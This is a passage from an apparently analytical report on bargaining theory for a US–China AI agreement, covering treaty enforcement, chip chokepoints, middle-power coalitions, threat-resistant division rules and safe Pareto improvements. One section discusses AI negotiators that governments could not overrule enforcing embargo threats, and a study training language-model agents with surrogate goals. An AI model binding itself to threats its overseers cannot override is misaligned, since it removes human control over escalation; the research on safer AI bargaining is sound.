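The precedents for Article XII include the Stuxnet computer worm, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case the target was much weaker than its attackers, so these cases are better evidence that the superpowers could stop a third country than that either could punish the other. The draft assumes that both superpowers can find and disable a dangerous project, and that neither will be deterred by the other's nuclear weapons. If sabotage would only delay a project,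 as several critics of AI deterrence believe, the penalty may be too small to keep the agreement in force.

Scher and colleagues would reply that no large penalty is necessary once governments understand the danger. They describe a race to superintelligence as "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat as illusory. In the compliance condition, *G* would then be zero or less. Retaliation would matter only for a government that doubts the danger or believes it can control the technology, but such a government is also the most likely to cheat.

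The withdrawal clause addresses the problem of shifting power. In the running example, L could not leave the agreement and return to a race worth 30, because it would have to give up its chips while F kept its own. Neither state could gain much by threatening to leave. But a state determined to build superintelligence would ignore the clause. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and developed nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions.

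Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The two superpowers could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or require chips to get regular approval from several states to keep working. Retaliation would be immediate and would do little harm to the state imposing it. Such devices would also create a new threat, because a state could use its switch to demand better terms. If each side could disable the other's chips to the same extent, these threats might largely cancel out.

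The route to the treaty starts with declarations and transparency, then adds secure communication and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. Binding limits come only after the two countries have tested ways to verify them.

### Why a third country might stay out

Restraint by the superpowers would make other countries safer whether or not they joined. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) shows how this can undermine an agreement. In one example, three countries pay for pollution control that benefits all of them equally. If the three are identical, each gets a payoff of about 2.67 when they act separately and 3.46 when all cooperate. But a country that leaves while the other two go on cooperating gets 3.50, so a three-way agreement cannot hold.

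Two of the three countries could threaten to stop cooperating if the third left, and doing so would reduce the third country's payoff to 2.67. The third country would not believe them, because each of them gets about 2.89 by continuing to cooperate. A separate penalty on the country that left would be more believable, and in this example it would have to take away only about 1 percent of that country's payoff.

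The draft treaty relies on penalties of this kind. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips or the factories that make them. MIRI adds that members could ban imports of AI services from non-members, and could offer supervised computing power and technical help to countries that joined. It expects non-members' supply of chips to shrink as the chips wear out. It acknowledges that researchers might move to non-member countries, and that many years of work on algorithms there could make up for a shortage of chips.

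### The countries that control the chip supply

The superpowers would need other countries' help to cut off the supply of chips. According to MIRI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch their smallest features. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the memory market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, lists chip-design software as another chokepoint.

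A customer cannot escape this dependence by replacing one supplier. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a second chip designer helps little if both designers use the same factory.

Taiwan's position is especially awkward, because Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would also let the council admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have good reason to ask for something in return for enforcing rules that two other countries can change without them.

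### How a coalition's alternative affects the terms

When several states bargain, two of them may be able to make a separate deal. Vohra and Ray extend Nash's theory to this case. Each state's own no-deal payoff is still part of the threat point, so the rule subtracts it before dividing the gains. What a smaller coalition could get acts only as a limit, so it changes the terms only if the coalition would otherwise do better by leaving.

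Suppose that L, F and a chip-producing state T can share 120 units. Without any agreement, L gets 30, F gets 10 and T gets 20. The surplus is 60, so each gains 20, which gives L 50, F 30 and T 40.

L and T together get 90 under these terms. If they could get only 80 without F, F could ignore a threat to leave it out. If the 80 were treated as their threat point instead, and the three states divided the remaining surplus equally, F would get only 20. If L and T could get 96 without F, they would leave unless they received at least that much, so the terms would become 53 for L, 24 for F and 43 for T. This extends the outside-option principle from single states to groups.

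How well a group would do by leaving also depends on how everyone else would respond. In the pollution example, a country gains by leaving because the others continue to help it. In Vohra and Ray's example of a research race between three firms, the two that stay together outcompete the one that leaves. This can keep all three in one consortium, but they divide the gains unequally despite starting out identical. An AI agreement resembles both examples, since outsiders benefit from the members' restraint but could fall far behind if the members shared technology.

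### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers might also form a coalition without waiting for the superpowers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that has no frontier developer but can influence how companies use AI, for example through its market or regulations.

Under one proposal, an agreement among middle powers would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and refuse AI services from outside. If a country crossed an agreed line in its AI research, the members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions and broad embargoes, and eventually full economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence.

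Supporters argue that middle powers cannot win the race and have little control over how safely the superpowers run it. Middle powers' best alternative to the coalition might be to side with one superpower and hope that it respects their independence afterwards. Supporters also expect a larger coalition to put more pressure on the superpowers to join. Either superpower could eventually isolate the other by joining, and neither would want to be left outside.

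The objection is that a superpower would deal with the members one at a time. Suppose ten countries can each do L 3 units of harm, and each values staying in the coalition at 1 unit more than leaving. L can avoid 3 units of harm by offering a member slightly more than 1, so it could break up the whole coalition by giving up about 10 units instead of suffering 30. If one member supplied something L could not replace, L might need to win over only that member.

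L could use threats as well as payments. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, notes that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to drop their taxes on digital services. It argues that a coalition would be harder to stop, and points out that the European Union passed its data protection law and AI Act despite American opposition. But EU members already share a market and institutions, which a new coalition would not have, and they would lose a lot by leaving.

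The proposal's defenders suggest heavy penalties for members that leave. In the example, with a penalty of 2 units, L would have to pay each member 3 units to leave and would no longer gain by doing so. But the other members would have to be willing to impose the penalty, which might hurt them too. The defenders also concede that the coalition would need governments that were afraid of superintelligence, since a country that joined only for economic reasons would be easy to buy off.

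Even a united coalition's sanctions might not deter a superpower that expected to build superintelligence within a few years, since it might accept enormous economic losses for a chance of lasting dominance. The defenders think sanctions could still slow its work while the coalition prepared stronger measures, but those measures would bring a much greater risk of war.

Forethought has a less ambitious plan, in which middle powers would use their leverage to keep access to American AI. They would keep supplying chips to the United States as long as it gave them access, and would threaten to sell to China if it did not. To stop the United States from withdrawing access once it no longer needed them, they could ask for kill switches on American data centres. Forethought advises them to press their demands early, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

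Chatham House describes the opposite choice, where a middle power commits fully to one superpower in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. A government might reasonably prefer this if it expects its partners to accept similar offers. But once it has given up other suppliers and partners, it has little to retaliate with if the superpower breaks its promise.

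## Can an agreement avoid rewarding threats?

Under Nash's 1953 theory, a state that gives up its means of retaliation can expect worse terms, so every government has a reason to acquire more ways to retaliate. If a government acquires a new threat that it could carry out without harming itself, its gain from the agreement rises by half the damage the threat could do, even if the threat is never carried out.

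Suppose L and F could each build a weapon, or gain control of a chokepoint, that would do 20 units of net harm to the other if the talks failed. Acquiring either would reduce a side's own payoff by 6 units. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

| | F builds nothing | F builds |
|---|---|---|
| L builds nothing | L 60, F 40 | L 50, F 44 |
| L builds | L 64, F 30 | L 54, F 34 |

Each state does better by building means of harm, whatever the other does. When both build, their threats cancel out and each is 6 units poorer. Together they have spent 12 of their 100 units, and a failure of the talks would now do far more damage.

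*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to extortion also encourages others to try it, whereas an ordinary bargain gives nobody a reason to harm you. If L made concessions to end an embargo on one mineral, suppliers of other minerals would have a reason to threaten embargoes too.

The usual reply is that states will reject terms that ignore real power, or will soon break them. Suppose F's embargo is in force throughout the talks and F can expect 47.5 units by holding out. An arbiter who recommended a 60–40 split, with 40 units for F, would be asking F to give up 7.5 units for nothing. A *threat-resistant rule*, under which threats improve a side's share less or not at all, must therefore distinguish the power a state would use anyway from harm it threatens only to win concessions.

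### Starting from what each side would do anyway

One such rule bases the threat point on what each side would do without a deal if it were not trying to influence the other. Neither L nor F would impose an embargo, because its own embargo would leave it worse off. The threat point therefore stays at (30, 10) and the terms at 60 and 40.

Power still has some effect under this rule. In the earlier case where F feared subjugation, F would halt both AI projects if the talks failed, because it preferred that to losing the race. The sabotage therefore counts under the rule, and the terms are 50 and 50. The rule also has the advantage that if the talks fail, neither side carries out a threat it regrets.

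But there may be more than one answer to what each side would do anyway. If each state would keep racing only as long as the other gave way, there are two possible threat points, each favouring a different state. A tiny change in payoffs can also shift the terms sharply. An embargo that leaves F a hundredth of a unit worse off does not count, and F gets 40. If F subsidised a domestic magnet industry that profited from the export ban, the embargo might instead leave F a hundredth of a unit better off. It would then count in full, and F would get about 50. The rule therefore gives F a reason to arrange its economy to profit from hurting L.

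### The ROSE value

The *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction, avoids this jump. When value is transferable, it averages two imaginary negotiations. In one, L commits first and F then does whatever is best for itself. F would get 10 from racing, so L gives F 10 in return for cooperating and keeps 90. In the other, F commits first, gives L 30 and keeps 70. The average is 60 for L and 40 for F, the same as in the Nash solution.

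Now suppose that F, going first, imposes its embargo whatever L does. L would then get only 10 by racing, so it would accept less in a deal. But the embargo also cuts the total from a deal by 25 units, so F ends up with 65 instead of 70. The rule's inventor proved more generally that the terms do not change even if every side can destroy the others' payoffs at no cost to itself. Other proofs show that the rule wastes nothing and gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself alone. If one side can act and the other can only pay, no other rule meets a short list of plausible conditions. The inventor has no equally satisfying proof for cases where both can act.

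The inventor also admits that the rule resists only unconditional threats. If F will impose the embargo only when L refuses to sign, L still gets 10 by refusing, but a deal is worth the full 100. F can keep 90 when it goes first, and each side averages 50. F gains 10 units, more than the 7.5 it gains in Nash's model, because its own loss of 5 no longer counts against it. Embargoes aimed at winning concessions are normally conditional, so in this case the ROSE value protects L less well than Nash's model, which it was meant to improve on.

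It does better than Nash's formula against very large threats. F can take at most the full 100 units when it goes first, however severe its threat, so L's average never falls below 45. Under Nash's formula, a threat with a net harm of 120 would leave L with nothing.

### Refusing some of the time

The threatened side can also discourage threats by how it responds to them. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who always refused less than $5 would give the proposer no reason to offer less. But if the two sincerely disagreed about what was fair, they would lose the whole $10.

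Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, suggests refusing unfair offers just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. Suppose a proposer offers $4 out of $10, keeping $6 if the responder accepts. If the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer can expect just under 6 × 5/6 = $5, slightly less than an even split would give. The responder still gets $4 about five times in six. In Astral Codex Ten's *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, Yudkowsky describes the aim as limiting the losses from honest disagreement. He acknowledges that nobody has derived the policy from first principles.

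*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* applies the same policy to threats. In its version of the game of chicken, a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves, a fair arrangement gives each driver 2, and a crash costs each 100. The other driver can swerve 97 percent of the time and still make the threat unprofitable. When failure would be terrible for the threatener, the target rarely has to refuse. Even so, a 3 percent chance of disaster in each confrontation would be hard to accept if the disaster were a nuclear war.

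Suppose F demands 47.5 units and will impose an embargo if L refuses, leaving L with 10 units and F with 5. To keep F's expected payoff below the 40 it would get without the threat, L should accept just under 82 percent of the time. L then averages 45 units when F makes the demand, compared with 52.5 if it always gave in. The policy benefits L only if it deters more than half of the demands F would otherwise make.

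L also needs a way to commit itself to refusing, because once F has made its demand, refusing leaves L with 10 instead of 52.5. In a discussion of the essay, one critic observes that F can try, for the same reason, to commit itself to making the demand whatever L's policy is. The theory does not explain why L should succeed and F fail.

The policy also assumes that a refusal is final. A player who demands $9 of the $10 and settles for an equal split when refused will average $7 if the demand is accepted half the time. Governments can nearly always resume negotiations, so F could open with an outrageous demand and lose little if L refused.

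In 2013, Yudkowsky first suggested that the sides waste part of the gains instead of risking them all. Suppose L sincerely thinks 60 for L and 40 for F is fair, while F thinks 52.5 and 47.5 is. They could sign a deal that gives L 52.5 and F 40 and leaves 7.5 units unused, perhaps by forgoing some trade. Neither gets more than the other considers fair, so neither gains by exaggerating its claim. F gets 40, about what it could expect under random refusal, and L gets 52.5 instead of an average of 45. But after signing, both would want to recover the unused 7.5 units. If F expected a share of them later, it would again have a reason to exaggerate.

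### Making failure less harmful

Bargainers who cannot agree on what is fair may still agree on a less destructive outcome if bargaining fails. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how they bargain that leaves each at least as well off as before, whatever each would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties about to fight over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had in the war.

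The two sides might disagree about those chances, and many other substitutes for war are possible, so they could have to bargain over which one to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues study what each side can secure without agreeing on a substitute. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program. Each program contains an ordinary bargaining strategy and a list of outcomes the player would accept if the two strategies led to a wasteful result. If the lists overlap, the programs select one of the least wasteful outcomes that appear on both.

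Lengthening the list in the right way carries little risk. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains why, using the example of two nations that dispute a territory worth 100 and would each lose 50 in a war. If their demands are compatible, the lists make no difference. If both demand everything, any outcome on both lists is better for both than war. Each nation can limit how much the outcomes it adds help its rival, so that the rival has no new reason to hold out for more.

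DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who reason this way get at least as much as they would in the efficient agreement they like least, and that the method cannot guarantee more. In the territorial dispute, a nation may therefore get none of the territory, but it will avoid the war.

The guarantee is weak for L and F, because an agreement that wastes nothing could still leave either state with zero. Being sure of zero does not help if the alternative is a race worth 30 to L and 10 to F. If both embargoes would leave F with −3, the guarantee is worth 3 units to F. If failure would mean a nuclear war that cost each state 1,000 units, the guarantee would be worth about 1,000 units to each. Safe Pareto improvements therefore protect against the worst outcomes but do little about unfair terms, because a state can still use threats to win the same concessions as before.

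The result also requires that the players know each other's payoffs, commit independently and can verify each other's commitments. Each must also believe that the other will not bargain harder because of the longer list. This last assumption seems doubtful for governments, because a government might well demand more if a clash of demands no longer led to war.

### When AI systems do the bargaining

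Governments cannot read each other's decision procedures, but AI systems negotiating for them might be able to. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes how such systems might behave and includes diplomacy between national AGI projects among its examples. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

The model has two phases. In the first, each system can bind itself to rules about how it will bargain, find out what the other has committed to, or prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. In the second, the systems state their demands and what they will do if the demands clash. If the demands are compatible, the systems make a deal. Otherwise, each does what it said it would.

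A system's commitments can depend on the other's. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other will eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. It might also refuse to learn what the other has committed to. If F's system knows that L's system is doing this, F's system gains nothing by rushing to commit to a high demand. But F's system can also refuse to learn L's commitments, and then both may commit to incompatible demands.

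DiGiovanni's model allows for the possibility that the systems anticipate each other incorrectly and so fail to reach an equilibrium. It assumes that all commitments are believable and that neither side has private information, and it leaves out the choices of the people who build the systems. The assumption about private information is especially unlikely to hold for national AI projects, because their progress is among the things governments most want to hide.

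The power to commit could make threats more common. An AI system that F could not overrule would enforce F's embargo threat, as Nash's umpire does, and make it worth 7.5 units again. The systems could also commit to settling clashes less destructively. How governments would use this power probably depends on what they build into the systems before negotiations begin.

Researchers have already tried to build one kind of safe Pareto improvement, the *surrogate goal*, into AI agents. A surrogate goal makes an agent care about something harmless as much as it cares about a real harm, so that a threatener can target the harmless thing instead. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business. The business's agent responds to a threat to burn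 $100 just as it would to the advertising threat. The rival is as likely to get its way as before, but if the agent refuses, the rival burns its own money and the business is unharmed.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly harmless one. Instructing a model to treat the two alike worked poorly. Training it to do so worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model detected the harmless threat, rewrote it as the ordinary one and responded to that in a separate conversation. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

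L could do the equivalent by promising to make the same concessions to stop F from burning 5 units of F's own wealth as it would to stop the embargo. F would have to believe that L's leaders would keep this promise, and voters would probably find it absurd. Governments might find it easier to give the goal to an AI negotiator, but they would then have to trust the negotiator with real concessions.

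### Is refusing to sell chips a threat?

A rule that discounts threats needs a way to recognise them. Yudkowsky proposes comparing a side's action with what the two sides would do if they were not coordinating and had never heard of each other. An action is a threat if it leaves both sides worse off than they would be in that case and a side takes it only to change the other's behaviour. By this test, a bank that repossesses a house after missed payments has not carried out a threat, because it would want the house anyway. Yudkowsky concedes that the concept is "not theoretically solid".

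Whether American chip controls count as a threat depends on the comparison. Washington can argue that it is withholding a favour, since no state owes advanced technology to a rival. In the earlier example of an unrestricted race, a supply of chips was worth 15 units to F but lowered L's payoff by 25, so L would refuse to sell even if refusing won no concessions from F. The United States also introduced its controls in 2022, before the two governments held their first AI dialogue. On this view, China should expect to offer something in return for their removal, as it would for anything else it wanted from the United States.

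Beijing can argue that the American chip export controls are a threat. Chinese companies bought advanced American chips before 2022, and American companies still want to sell them. Washington has also allowed H20 sales in exchange for magnets and H200 sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. It would probably not have made those deals if it believed every sale damaged its security.

The test depends on whether Washington would keep the controls if China could offer nothing for their removal, and nobody can observe that. Washington's willingness to sell does not settle the question, because people often sell things they would otherwise keep. The answer may also differ by chip, and seems more likely to be yes for the most advanced chips, which Washington has not offered to sell, than for the H20.

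The choice of baseline can affect the terms as much as an embargo. Suppose ordinary chip sales would earn L 3 units and benefit F by 15, and the no-deal payoffs of 30 for L and 10 for F include those sales. If refusing to sell counts as a threat, the rule disregards the refusal, and L gets 60 and F gets 40. If L is only withholding a favour, the threat point excludes the sales. The no-deal payoffs are then 27 and −5, and L gets 66 and F gets 34. Six units for each state therefore depend on whether the refusal is classed as a threat.

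China could use Washington's argument to defend its own controls. Beijing can say that it has security reasons for refusing to supply rare earths to a rival's armed forces, regardless of any concessions it hopes to win. If both governments succeed with this argument, the rule discounts neither side's controls, and the agreement again rewards threats.

Hostility makes the problem worse. If L values F's weakness for its own sake, almost any harm to F serves L's interests and so counts as something L would do anyway. A state that wished its rival well could not claim this, so the rule would give better terms to the more hostile state, which is close to the opposite of what the rule's supporters want.

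The ROSE value has the reverse problem of sometimes giving too little compensation for real favours. If L and F had already limited their training runs, handing over the chips might leave L 8 units worse off and F 15 units better off. Where L can act and F can only pay, the rule compensates L with exactly 8 units and leaves the whole net gain of 7 to F, whereas the Nash solution would divide that gain equally. A state that had spent decades building a chip industry would object to selling its products at cost.

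Two governments might avoid the argument by agreeing to count the controls in force before the talks began and discount any that either side introduced later. This would discourage new embargoes during the talks, but it would also encourage each side to impose as many as it could beforehand.

### Treaties signed under pressure

International law already prohibits some kinds of pressure in treaty negotiations. Under Article 52 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The Convention came into force in 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States has signed but not ratified it, but lawyers generally regard the rule in Article 52 as customary law that binds every state.

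The article does not mention economic pressure. At the Vienna conference that adopted the Convention, nineteen states, most of them developing countries, proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that such a vague ground would let states escape from treaties they regretted. The compromise was a separate declaration (UN General Assembly, *Declaration and Resolutions Adopted by the United Nations Conference*, 1969). It "solemnly condemns" military, political or economic pressure that coerces a state into a treaty in violation of sovereign equality and free consent, but it does not make the resulting treaty void. The conference attached the declaration to its Final Act, the formal record of its work, and not to the Convention (United Nations, 1969).

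Two later UN texts repeated the condemnation but did not change Article 52. A 1970 declaration recalled that states have a duty to refrain from economic coercion aimed against another state's political independence. The General Assembly's *Human rights and unilateral coercive measures* (2014) reaffirmed that no state may use economic measures to make another subordinate its sovereign rights.

An AI treaty that L signed to escape F's embargo would therefore be valid, but one it signed because F had unlawfully threatened to bomb its data centres would be void. Threats of sabotage are harder to classify because governments disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force. Article 52 also covers only how a state obtains a treaty, so it would not void the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues just because the draft lets members use force against a later breach.

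The law therefore makes economic leverage more valuable than military leverage. A concession that F won by threatening an attack would be legally insecure, even if no court could make F give it back, while one won through an embargo would stand. This gives states a good reason to prefer embargoes to attacks, but it does nothing to stop them from spending resources on new chokepoints.

Extending Article 52 to economic pressure might do more harm than good. The United States and China restricted each other's trade throughout their talks in 2025 and 2026, so either could have claimed that it signed any treaty under pressure. If L could cancel the treaty on those grounds at any time, F would have little reason to make concessions in return for L's signature. Judges would also have to decide whether a ban on chip sales was coercion or a refusal to help a rival.
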